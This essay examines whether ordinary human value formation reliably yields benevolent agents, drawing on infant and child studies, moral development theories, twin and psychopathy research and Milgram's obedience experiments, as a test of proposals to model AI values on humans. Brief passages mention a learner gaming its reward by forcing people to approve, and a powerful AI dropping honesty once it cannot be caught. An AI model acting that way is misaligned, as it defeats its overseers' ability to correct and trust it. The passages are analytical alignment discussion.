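# Whether Ordinary Human Value Formation Reliably Produces Benevolent Agents

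## What it would mean for human value formation to be reliable

Value formation is the process by which innate drives, learning, culture and reflection shape what an agent cares about. A human infant starts with a few drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain. Parents, friends, schools and religions build on these, and an adult may later revise the resulting values through reflection. Most people end up decent towards those around them, and many come to care deeply about them.

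Human value formation is the only known process that produces intelligent agents who care about one another, but it also formed the people who carried out the genocides of the twentieth century. Many of them were ordinary people with no mental disorder or history of unusual cruelty, and they often believed they were right to kill.

Psychologists, historians and moral philosophers have worked on this question for decades. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence, because some researchers want to give machines good values by studying, and partly reproducing, how people acquire theirs. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose raising an AI system much like a child. They warn against relying too heavily on the comparison, but add that humans are the only known example of generally intelligent organisms with aligned values. Shard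 theory, an account of how values form that the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarised in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), draws on the same example.

Whether the human record supports or undermines such proposals depends on what one means by good values, and the technical literature gives little help in defining them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. They rely instead on "preferences", which in practice can be reduced to a record of which of two options a person picked. Such a record leaves out why the person chose that option, and a benevolent agent differs from a merely well-behaved one in its reasons for acting.

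### Benevolence, decency and safety

Benevolence is a standing motive to promote the good of others for their own sake. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, illustrates "for their own sake" with Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building. Her motive is benevolent if she ultimately wants Jim to live, but not if she ultimately wants a benefit for herself and saves him to get it.

Psychological egoists hold that people only ever help others as a means to their own good. If they were right, no upbringing could produce a benevolent agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* says that experiments cast doubt on egoism but do not settle the dispute. It also rejects an old argument for egoism, that all desires resemble hunger because a hungry person wants food only for the feeling of satisfaction. A parent may give up money she needs so that her children will prosper long after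 she is dead. She will not be there to enjoy the outcome, so her desire is for their prosperity and not for a feeling of her own. The example shows that some desires do not work like hunger, but it does not show how common they are or how far they reach beyond one's own children.

Benevolence can be mixed with self-interest. A driver who slows down near a playground because she cares about the children and also fears prosecution still acts partly for the children's sake. But benevolence must be more than a passing impulse, which is why the definition requires a standing motive.

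Decency, unlike benevolence, means keeping to the norms of one's community from any motive. Someone who returns a borrowed book on the promised day simply to keep his word acts decently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his motive as moral but not altruistic. Someone who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it has a benevolent motive. A community can have a good deal of decency without any benevolence. The encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* classes John Stuart Mill as both a utilitarian and an egoist. He favoured social measures that would lead egoistic people to act for the general good, as utilitarian standards require. If these measures had worked perfectly, everyone would have behaved well without needing to care about anyone else. Because decency depends on a community's norms, a person can also be decent in this sense while persecuting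 others, if the norms call for it.

Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as any other customer is a good test of these distinctions. According to the passage in Higher Philosophy's *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, he may do this in a buyers' market only to avoid losing trade, so his honest prices do not prove that he acts on a principle of honesty. The philosopher Velleman adds a second shopkeeper, who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, the second man's act has moral worth and the first man's has none. Both men are decent, but neither is benevolent, because the first wants to keep his customers and the second wants to do his duty. A benevolent shopkeeper would charge the fair price because he does not want the child to go home short of money.

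All three shopkeepers look the same to a customer. Kant conceded, in the passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* reproduces, that motives are hardest to tell apart when a person does his duty and also has a direct inclination to do it. The differences show when conditions change. If every rival shop closes, the shopkeeper who was honest for the sake of trade loses his reason to be honest. If the authorities announce that cheating a certain class of customer is permitted, or even a duty, the shopkeeper who was honest out of duty may start to cheat. The third, who was honest because he cared about his customers, still has his reason, provided that his concern extends to the customer in front of him.

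Safety, in the minimal sense of not causing a catastrophe, is easy to mistake for benevolence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely and turn down opportunities to seize control, and that the motives behind this conduct need not be especially human-like. An agent could thus be safe without being benevolent. A benevolent agent could also be unsafe, because someone who sincerely wants to help may be wrong about what would help. A ruler with an army can do far more damage through such a mistake than a friend can.

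The other property is harmlessness due to lack of opportunity. Most people have never killed anyone, but most have also never held a weapon over a prisoner, received an order to fire, or had a population at their mercy. Their clean records are weak evidence about what they would do with the means and opportunity, just as the clean record of the first of Kant's shopkeepers is weak evidence about how he would treat customers if he had no competitors.

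### Three senses of "reliably"

Someone who calls value formation reliable is making at least one of three claims. It may be reliable across people, so that nearly everyone who grows up under ordinary conditions becomes benevolent. It may be reliable across situations, so that a benevolent person keeps acting benevolently when authority, fear, propaganda or profit gives them reason not to. Or it may be reliable across levels of power, so that the same person would still act well if nobody could resist, punish or notice what they did.

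Value formation can be reliable across people but fail badly across situations, as in a village where everyone is kind to neighbours and would shoot strangers on command. Machine learning researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, a change from the conditions in which an agent learned its behaviour to conditions it has not met. A gain in power is one such change, and it deserves separate treatment because it also removes other people's means of correcting an agent that has gone wrong. There is also less evidence about it, since few people have ever held great power and most of those who did had sought it.

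A process that is reliable by everyday standards may still not be reliable enough when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent acts well in 99.9% of decisions where a failure would be a disaster. If failures are independent, its chance of making *n* such decisions without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 decisions, that chance is about 37%, and it falls below one half at the 693rd. To have a 99% chance of making all 1,000 without a failure, the agent would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000.

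How much reliability is enough therefore depends on the task. Carlsmith points out that an image classifier can be good enough in practice without matching human judgement on every picture, as long as it gets enough cases right, including new kinds of cases. An error rate of one in a thousand hardly matters for sorting photographs of cats, but it is serious when a single error cannot be undone.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because agents can differ widely even when the average is the same. If 999 people in 1,000 never fail and one always does, the average is again 99.9%, but a person picked at random has a 99.9% chance of getting through all 1,000 decisions without failing. In that case the sensible remedy is to pick people carefully. The failure rate may also change sharply with circumstances, so that a rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to the rate in a civil war.

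Some causes act on many agents at once. One order or propaganda campaign can reach thousands of people in the same week. Copies of an AI model can be linked even more tightly, since many copies can run on different hardware and do exactly the same thing, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan. Suppose 1,000 copies face the same decision, each with a 0.1% risk of failure, and always act alike. There is a 99.9% chance that none fails and a 0.1% chance that they all do. The average is still one failure per 1,000 decisions, but the failures all happen together, which makes them harder to correct. If one official among 1,000 goes wrong, the others may overrule that official, but if all 1,000 go wrong together, nobody is left to overrule them. Shared causes also make a good record weaker evidence, since 1,000 good decisions by identical copies in identical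 circumstances are no more informative than one.

### Some terms from artificial intelligence

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Researchers use "the alignment problem" broadly. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, list toxic speech, false statements and unauthorised actions by AI agents among the harms it covers.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A reward function scores the system's actions, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who takes the human brain as his starting point, describes a human equivalent in which pain lowers the score, eating when hungry raises it, and various social drives also affect it. He also describes a standard danger that a capable learner may find flaws in the reward function,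 which is only somebody's attempt to specify good behaviour. For example, if human approval raises the score, the learner could get a high score by forcing people to approve.

Aydin and colleagues divide the training of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, into two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This is imitative learning, in which the model learns to produce what a human writer would produce in the same context and picks up whatever values the text contains. Post-training then teaches the model to hold a conversation, reinforcing some of the behaviour it has acquired and suppressing the rest. This stage often includes reinforcement learning, with scores based on human judgements.

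A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason not to count on such a system working out for itself that it ought to be kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent could have a great deal of that skill and want only to count grains of sand. The thesis implies that good goals have to come from something other than intelligence. It concerns only what is possible, so it does not show that a superintelligence would have bad goals.

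### The template argument

Human beings are an obvious source of motives for AI. Bostrom noted that a digital mind modeled directly on a person, for instance by copying the brain in fine detail, might inherit that person's motives and might keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence, though they could easily become corrupted in the copying or afterwards. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), Hinton proposed a related idea, giving AI something like a mother's care for her baby. He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

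The reasoning behind such proposals can be reconstructed as four premises. None of these writers states the premises in these words, and some would reject at least one of them.

1. Ordinary development gives most people real concern for others.
2. That concern governs what they do when it matters.
3. The process that produces it can be reproduced or adapted in a machine.
4. The result stays benevolent as the machine's capability and power grow.

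Therefore human value formation is a safe model for designing agents.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The first is that human development reliably produces benevolence across people. If it produces only decency, a machine that copied the process would adopt the norms of its surroundings, good or bad. The second premise requires reliability across situations, and the main evidence against it is that ordinary people have taken part in atrocities. The fourth requires reliability across levels of power, which is the hardest to test in humans because nobody has had the powers of a superintelligence.

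The third premise is about engineering, and it could mean copying the whole process or borrowing parts of it. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, rejects "slavishly copying" human social instincts. Those instincts developed in creatures with human bodies, growing up in human cultures at human speed, and the same drives might produce different conduct in a machine. No designer should want to reproduce some of them, such as bloodlust. Borrowing selectively makes the argument easier to defend in one respect, because a bad human record would not refute it. The argument then requires only that the process sometimes produces benevolent people and that somebody can find out how. But a good human record would no longer support the argument very strongly, because a designer who has removed spite, childhood and the human body has made a new kind of agent.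 The fact that most people turn out well is only indirect evidence about how that agent will behave.

Byrnes also comes closest to stating the argument outright. He reasons that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if humans cannot, the outlook is hopeless whatever anyone builds. This is a persuasive reason to study human drives, but it doesn't establish the template argument's conclusion, because it shows only that a good outcome is possible, not how often to expect one. It also doesn't account for the fact that people have achieved what they have in large numbers and with roughly comparable strength, each able to notice and resist what the others did. Byrnes lists this among his own worries, since honesty and helpfulness may rest partly on the chance of getting caught, and a sufficiently powerful machine would run no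 such risk.

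## What children come to care about, and for whom

The first premise of the template argument is that ordinary development gives most people real concern for others. Psychologists have looked for early signs of that concern in babies, who have been taught too little to be merely following their community's norms.

### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. Babies of 6 and 10 months watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up from below, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 older babies and all 12 of the younger ones reached for the helper. *Not Noble Savages after all* (Wynn, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) reviews later work in which babies accepted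 a small offering from a nice character over a larger one from a mean character, unless the difference was extreme.

Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the hill result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months. Sixteen reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies consortium then tested 567 babies aged between about 5 and 10 months across 37 laboratories, and again about half chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, its report, concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or does not exist. Both teams showed the scenes on video, whereas the babies in 2007 watched a live show, so the format may explain part of the difference, though a preference that depends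 on live presentation would not be very robust.

More recent work with newborns points the other way. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two looping animations side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing another down. Fourteen of 18 babies looked longer at the helping. When the pushed ball was inert, so there was no one to help, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. In a second group of 18, 14 again looked longer at the helping, but the team could not rerun the inert version. The samples are small, and Geraci and colleagues leave open whether infants' earliest responses are moral. Looking longer at a kind act is also far from benevolence, since a baby might prefer helpful characters simply because they are good to have around.

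### Helping before anyone asks

Toddlers provide better evidence because they can do something about another person's problem. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 children aged 18 months in a room with a man who kept running into small difficulties. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or bumped into closed cabinet doors with his hands full of magazines. Each of the ten tasks had a control version in which he had no problem. In one, he threw the marker down on purpose.

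In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed it than when he didn't, so they were not just picking up markers for fun. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helping came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or mentioned his problem. Nobody rewarded or praised them. Three young chimpanzees also fetched objects that a familiar keeper was reaching for, but they did not reliably help in the other kinds of task.

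Some evidence suggests that young children don't help others only for their own benefit. *The roots of human altruism* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2009) notes that external rewards make young children less inclined to help, which would be odd if they helped to get something for themselves. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tried to test whether two-year-olds want a person to be helped or want to be the one who helps. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The pupils narrowed when the adult got help, and it made little difference whether the child or someone else provided it. A child who only wanted credit should have cared who helped. Few studies have come closer to observing concern for another's sake in a two-year-old, but a passing response in a laboratory does not establish a standing motive.

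It is less clear how far this willingness extends to strangers. In most of these experiments, the child first plays with the adult, perhaps rolling a ball back and forth. Wynn and colleagues report that children later helped about half as much when researchers replaced the game with a friendly greeting and warm thanks. They conjecture that children would give a complete stranger little or no spontaneous help.

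Researchers also disagree about where helping comes from. Warneken and Tomasello argue that 18-month-olds are too young to have received much verbal encouragement. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* sets out Kärtner and Köster's view that helping develops through everyday interactions with caregivers, whose encouragement and praise early in the second year matter both at the time and later. The template argument is compatible with either view, since it requires only that ordinary development produces concern. But if Kärtner and Köster are right, copying the process requires copying the caregivers' role too.

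### The limits of children's concern

Children begin to care about fairness and to favour their own group at about the same age. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach showed this in *Egalitarianism in young children* (2008) with 229 children aged three to eight, who divided sweets between themselves and another child. In each of three games, the chooser could give them one sweet each or pick an alternative. In the first game, the alternative was one for the chooser and none for the other child, so the chooser could be generous without giving anything up. In the second, it was one for the chooser and two for the other. In the third, it was two for the chooser and none for the other, which made this the hardest game in which to share.

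The overwhelming majority of three- and four-year-olds behaved selfishly, while most seven- and eight-year-olds preferred to remove inequality, whichever child it favoured. In the third game, eight-year-olds chose equality about half the time when the other child came from their own class, but only 12% of the time when the child came from another. According to National Geographic's *Children learn to share by age 7-8*, willingness to give up a sweet for a child from another group fell with age. Scientific American notes that the children could not tell who the other player was, so they were not just trying to please particular friends. The decline with age may not be general, since other researchers have found that eight-year-olds share more with outsiders than six-year-olds do.

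Children can favour their own group even when its members, unlike classmates, have no history together. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) randomly assigned five-year-olds to colour groups and showed them unfamiliar children from both. The groups did not compete or differ in status. The five-year-olds still liked children of their own colour more, gave them more, and expected better behaviour from them. After hearing stories about both groups, they also remembered more of the good things about their own. This selective memory is the most troubling result, because it will soon give a child what looks like evidence for the prejudice.

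Hostility may start even earlier. In one series of experiments that Wynn and colleagues describe, babies under a year old chose between two items, such as mittens of different colours, and then watched one puppet share their taste and another reject it. Over 80% preferred the puppet that shared their taste. Further experiments suggested that babies preferred a puppet that harmed the one that disagreed with them to a puppet that helped it. These experiments used puppet methods similar to those in the hill experiment, so their findings deserve the same caution.

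The evidence for spite in older children comes from explicit choices, so it does not require interpreting a baby's reach. When offered either two items each or one for themselves and none for the other child, many children chose the second, giving up an item to stay ahead. Children under seven also mostly preferred two for themselves and one for the other over two each. These preferences weaken with age, and Wynn and colleagues credit culture and reasoning with much of what is most impressive in adult morality. If they are right, adults' decency depends heavily on what their culture teaches and on the premises they reason from.

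### How norms become a person's own

Psychologists disagree about how a child turns other people's rules into convictions. Three influential accounts imply different outcomes for a child who grows up in a cruel society.

Lawrence Kohlberg thought moral development was mainly the growth of reasoning. He asked boys about dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug his dying wife needs, and scored their reasons rather than their answers. He arranged the reasons in six stages, grouped into three levels. At the first level, a child thinks about punishment and personal advantage. At the second, the conventional level, a person wants to meet the expectations of others and later to uphold law and social order. A person judges the laws themselves by principles such as rights and justice only at the third level. When Kohlberg's group followed his original subjects for about twenty years, few reached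 that level.

A child in a cruel society would therefore usually grow up to defend its laws, and get better at defending them with age. Reaching the conventional level of moral development would not prevent this, because people at that level characteristically uphold the social order. Principled objections would come from the minority who develop beyond it.

Elliot Turiel argued that Kohlberg had underestimated young children. He found that even preschoolers distinguish moral rules from conventions, which an authority can change. Most children accept that pupils may call a teacher by her first name if she permits it, but most say that hitting is wrong even if she permits it, because it hurts.

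Turiel's account is the most hopeful about a child in a cruel society, who should still see that hurting people for no reason is wrong, whatever the government says. But false beliefs about who is dangerous or who deserves punishment can convince the child that there is a reason, such as self-defence. Nazi educators, for example, taught German children that Jews were a menace. Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules may also be less firm than he supposed. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about harms such as whipping a sailor for being drunk on duty, and many more accepted the whipping when it took place centuries ago, when custom and law allowed it. Authority therefore does affect how people judge at least some harms.

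Martin Hoffman's account of moral development starts from feeling. Very young children become distressed when someone else is distressed, and one-year-olds will stroke a crying person or hand over a toy. When a child hurts someone, parents build on this response by pointing out the victim's pain and the child's part in causing it, which Hoffman called induction. After many such episodes, the child feels guilt at the thought of hurting someone, even when no parent is present. Hoffman recognised that empathy is biased towards familiar people and those whose suffering is in view.

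On his account, much depends on whose pain adults point out to children. Parents who talk about the suffering of a persecuted group may raise a child who resists the general view of that group, but if they talk only about the feelings of relatives and neighbours, the child will be gentle at home and feel little for the people being driven out of the next street.

The experiments on sharing fit Hoffman's account best, because the children in them show concern, but more for some people than for others. Turiel's account explains why people who harm others so often feel a need to justify it, which Hoffman's does not. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that people in a cruel society remain capable of concern, but whom they feel it for can be influenced. None of the three accounts gives grounds for expecting most children in such a society to become benevolent towards its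 victims.

### What upbringing can and cannot change

Twin studies suggest that the home does not explain most of the difference between kind and unkind children, even though the direction of children's concern depends so much on adults. These studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait's correlation is r₁ between identical twins and r₂ between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of its heritability, the portion of the differences between people associated with genetic differences, is 2(r₁ − r₂). The portion due to the environment that twins share is 2r₂ − r₁. With correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, for example, heritability is 0.50 and the shared environment accounts for 0.10. The remaining 0.40 reflects individual experience and measurement error. The method assumes that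 identical twins are not treated more similarly than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

Knafo and Plomin (2006) applied this approach to prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and comforting, in 9,319 pairs of British twins whose parents rated them at several ages. Heritability rose from about 0.32 at age two to 0.61 at age seven, while the effect of the shared environment fell from 0.47 to 0.03. The heritability at age seven is somewhat high but not extraordinary. Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled fifty years of twin research on more than 17,000 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49.

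Upbringing could still matter a great deal, because heritability describes only differences within a particular population. An influence that affects every child equally creates no differences between them, so it doesn't change the estimate, however strong it is. If every school in a country taught contempt for a minority, a twin study there could still find a tiny effect of shared environment, because children from different homes would all have absorbed the same contempt. Knafo and Plomin's result suggests that, within the ordinary range of British homes, upbringing explained little of the difference in how helpful seven-year-olds were. It also suggests that the same good upbringing will leave some children much less caring than others.

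Upbringing can have severe effects when it falls outside the ordinary range. When the Ceaușescu regime fell in 1989, large numbers of Romanian children were living in institutions with little stimulation and almost no individual care. Michael Rutter and his colleagues followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions. Those who left before the age of six months mostly came to resemble children adopted within Britain. Many of those who stayed longer had lasting difficulties even after years in good homes, including indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers. About a fifth of the children who stayed longer remained free of the main problems into adulthood.

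Families choose which children to adopt, so adoption studies cannot fully separate the effect of the new home from differences between the children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with this by randomly assigning 136 institutionalised children to foster care or the usual arrangements. When the children were about 12, Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured their callous-unemotional traits (a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings). Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than children who had never lived in one. Foster care reduced the traits among boys but made no detectable difference among girls.

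Neglect can damage a child's capacity for concern, and good care can restore some of it. A tolerable home therefore seems necessary for many children to develop that capacity, but that does not make it sufficient. Raising an AI in a loving family could work only if the AI responded to care as a child does.

### How much psychopathy can explain

Some people seem to lack almost all concern for others. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines shallow emotion, a lack of remorse, manipulativeness and persistent antisocial behaviour. If people with psychopathy carried out most atrocities, those atrocities would be weak evidence against the first premise, because the killers would be known exceptions to normal development.

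Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary widely. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of 11,497 adults in the general population and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. When they included only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical instrument, their estimate fell to 1.2%. Coid and colleagues (2009) used a shorter version of the checklist in a British household survey and found a prevalence of 0.6%.

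Much of this variation comes from the instruments. A trained rater using the full checklist interviews the person, consults records, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, with a usual threshold of 30 out of 40. Other studies use self-report questionnaires, which may pick up boldness or selfishness that a clinician would not count. Psychopathic traits also vary gradually from person to person, so moving the threshold a few points changes how many people are classed as psychopaths.

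Psychopathy is too rare, on any of these estimates, to explain mass participation in a massacre. A conscripted unit of 500 that reflects the general population would contain about 6 psychopaths at 1.2% and about 23 at 4.5%. If 400 of the 500 take part in a massacre, at least 377 of them are not psychopaths even on the higher estimate.

This reasoning is weakest on recruitment. At a rate of 1.2%, a country with 40 million adults has 480,000 psychopaths, which might be enough to staff a genocide if the regime could find them. But for psychopaths to fill even half of its killing units, their share of those units would have to be more than 40 times their share of the population. Volunteering and deliberate selection could raise their share somewhat, and a few remorseless people may do disproportionate harm as leaders or instigators. Where the killers are conscripts, reservists or the men of a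 village, though, most of them must have had the ordinary capacity for concern.

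## Obedience and willing cooperation in the laboratory

If most of the men in a conscripted killing unit had an ordinary capacity for concern, something must have stopped that concern from governing their actions. According to the second premise of the template argument, this does not happen often. Social psychologists began testing this in the 1960s by asking volunteers to hurt a stranger.

People may do harm at someone else's bidding for different reasons. Coercion works by threat, as when a conscript fires because his officer will shoot him if he doesn't. Obedience needs no threat. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) defines it as willingness to meet a legitimate authority's demands, even when they conflict with one's own values. Conformity means going along with what other people do or say without being ordered to. In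 Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people who heard a group give an obviously wrong answer agreed with it about 32% of the time, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026). Finally, someone who identifies with a cause may do harm because he thinks the cause is worth it.

An observer may not be able to tell coercion, obedience and belief apart, but they have different remedies. A coerced man stops when the threat goes away, and an obedient one stops when the authority withdraws the order. A believer may carry on in both cases and do more than anyone asked.

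### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran 23 versions of his experiment in 1961 and 1962. He advertised for members of the public to join a study of memory. Each volunteer met an experimenter and a second volunteer, who was secretly working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The experimenter attached the learner to an electrode in the next room and sat the teacher in front of a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels near the top warned of severe danger.

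The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and had to punish each mistake with a shock one step stronger than the last. The learner received no shocks, but in the baseline version the teacher heard his protests through the wall. The learner grunted at first, demanded to be let out at 150 volts, later screamed, and eventually fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter was supposed to use four prods in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. The teacher kept his payment whatever he did, and nobody threatened him, so the experiment did not involve coercion.

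Of the 40 men in the baseline version, 25 went all the way to 450 volts. That was 500 times the rate that psychiatrists had predicted after reading the plan, according to Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, who checked the results against Milgram's handwritten records. The rate changed enormously when Milgram altered the set-up:

| What Milgram changed | Participants who went to 450 volts |
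|---|---|
| Baseline: learner heard through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
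| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

When participants could choose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 went to the maximum, so a wish to hurt people cannot explain the baseline result. Concern for the learner also had some effect. Participants were less willing to continue when he was in the room, and less willing still when they had to touch him, as we would expect if people feel most empathy for those they can see suffering. But this concern could lose most of its effect when the learner was behind a wall or someone else pressed the switch.

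Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so the individual percentages are rough. A result of 25 out of 40, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 47% and 76%. Haslam and colleagues therefore combined the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) went that far. Obedience varied reliably with the experimenter's explicit direction to raise the voltage, his presence in the room, the teacher's distance from the learner and the example of defiant peers. The prestige of the setting made no reliable difference, and 19 of 40 people still went to the end in a shabby office in Bridgeport, away from Yale.

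The familiar claim that most people will electrocute a stranger on command therefore holds for the baseline and several similar versions, but not for the experiments as a whole. But the variation is as troubling for the template argument as the average is, because a person with a settled concern for others should not need to see two companions refuse first.

### Later replications

Ethics committees would not permit Milgram's full procedure today, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released. In Milgram's experiments, 79% of those who continued past that point went on to the end, so a participant's choice at 150 volts was a fair guide to what they would do later.

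Burger tested 70 adults. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the share willing to continue was 70%, compared with 82.5% in the version of Milgram's experiment that Burger copied. If 79% of Burger's willing participants had gone on to 450 volts, as in 1961, the full rate would have been about 55%. Nobody could check whether people in 2006 would have behaved like people in 1961 for the rest of the session. Burger also let some participants watch another person refuse, but this did not significantly reduce obedience. Milgram found a much larger effect with two defiant companions, so it may take more than one dissenter to make refusal seem possible.

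In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in Poland and found obedience about as high as Milgram had. Quartz's *Researchers have replicated a notorious social experiment* describes the sample as 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69. In some sessions the learner was a woman, because the team thought shocking a woman would violate Polish norms more seriously. So few people refused that the study couldn't show whether the learner's sex made a difference. PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* reports that 90% went to the "maximum level", but the machine had only ten buttons, so the maximum was much easier to reach than with Milgram's thirty. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Burger's 70%, which counts people who were ready to continue after hearing the learner demand his release.

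A later Polish experiment tested whether a relationship with the victim would protect him. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, had half of their 80 participants teach the learner for about eight minutes before testing him. Of those who had taught him, 77.5% went to 150 volts, compared with 90% of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.73 to 9.32. The experimenter had to prod participants who had taught the learner significantly more often, so teaching him seems to have made them more reluctant to continue, though it did not reliably make them stop.

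### Whether the participants believed in the shocks

These results are weak evidence about people's willingness to do harm if the participants thought nobody was being harmed. Gina Perry, a psychologist who worked through Milgram's archive at Yale, has argued that many participants suspected a trick. She and others also found that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods, so some people faced more pressure than Milgram's published account implies.

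In a follow-up questionnaire, Milgram asked participants whether they had believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* gives the answers of 658 of them. About 56% said they had fully believed it. Another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was, and the rest were unsure or thought he wasn't. Milgram considered this good enough, but the people who said they had fully believed were less likely to go to 450 volts. Of these 369 people, 139 (38%) did so, compared with 151 (52%) of the other 289. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) found a similar relationship in an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant.

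Scepticism therefore probably inflated the headline rates. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports on a study of post-session interviews which suggests that trust was also involved. A participant could think the shocks were painful and still assume that Yale would not let a man die in its laboratory. But someone who has just followed orders to hurt a stranger has a strong motive to remember having seen through the deception. Even by the participants' own accounts, more than a third of those who fully believed the shocks were real continued to the final one.

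The distress of Milgram's participants shows that they responded to apparent suffering, but not that they believed the shocks were real. Many of them sweated, laughed nervously and argued with the experimenter. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) restaged the procedure with a computer-generated learner, and participants still showed signs of stress even though they knew she was not real.

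### Submission or commitment

Milgram's explanation was that people can switch between two modes of acting. In the autonomous mode, they direct their own behaviour and feel responsible for it. In what he called the agentic state, they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and hand over responsibility to that person. Their values stay the same but no longer control what they do. This would explain why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room, and why almost everyone continued when someone else pressed the switches.

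In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), the social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute Milgram's explanation of his results. They argue that participants continued when they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals more than with the learner, which they call engaged followership. On this view, the participants knew they were hurting someone and believed the research justified it. After Milgram had explained the experiment and praised their contribution to science, one participant wrote that he was "happy to have been of service".

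The fourth prod can test the two accounts against each other because it is the only one that is plainly an order. If people had surrendered their will to an authority, it should have worked best. Instead, people often continued when told that the experiment required it, but typically refused when told that they had no choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Not Obedience But Followership* notes similar evidence from Burger's replication.

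This is a problem for Milgram's account, but there are at least two other explanations. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, point out that a polite request from an authority can amount to a command. The fourth prod also contradicted an assurance that participants could leave whenever they liked, which may have provoked them to leave. And the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted the first three prods, so they might have refused whatever he said next.

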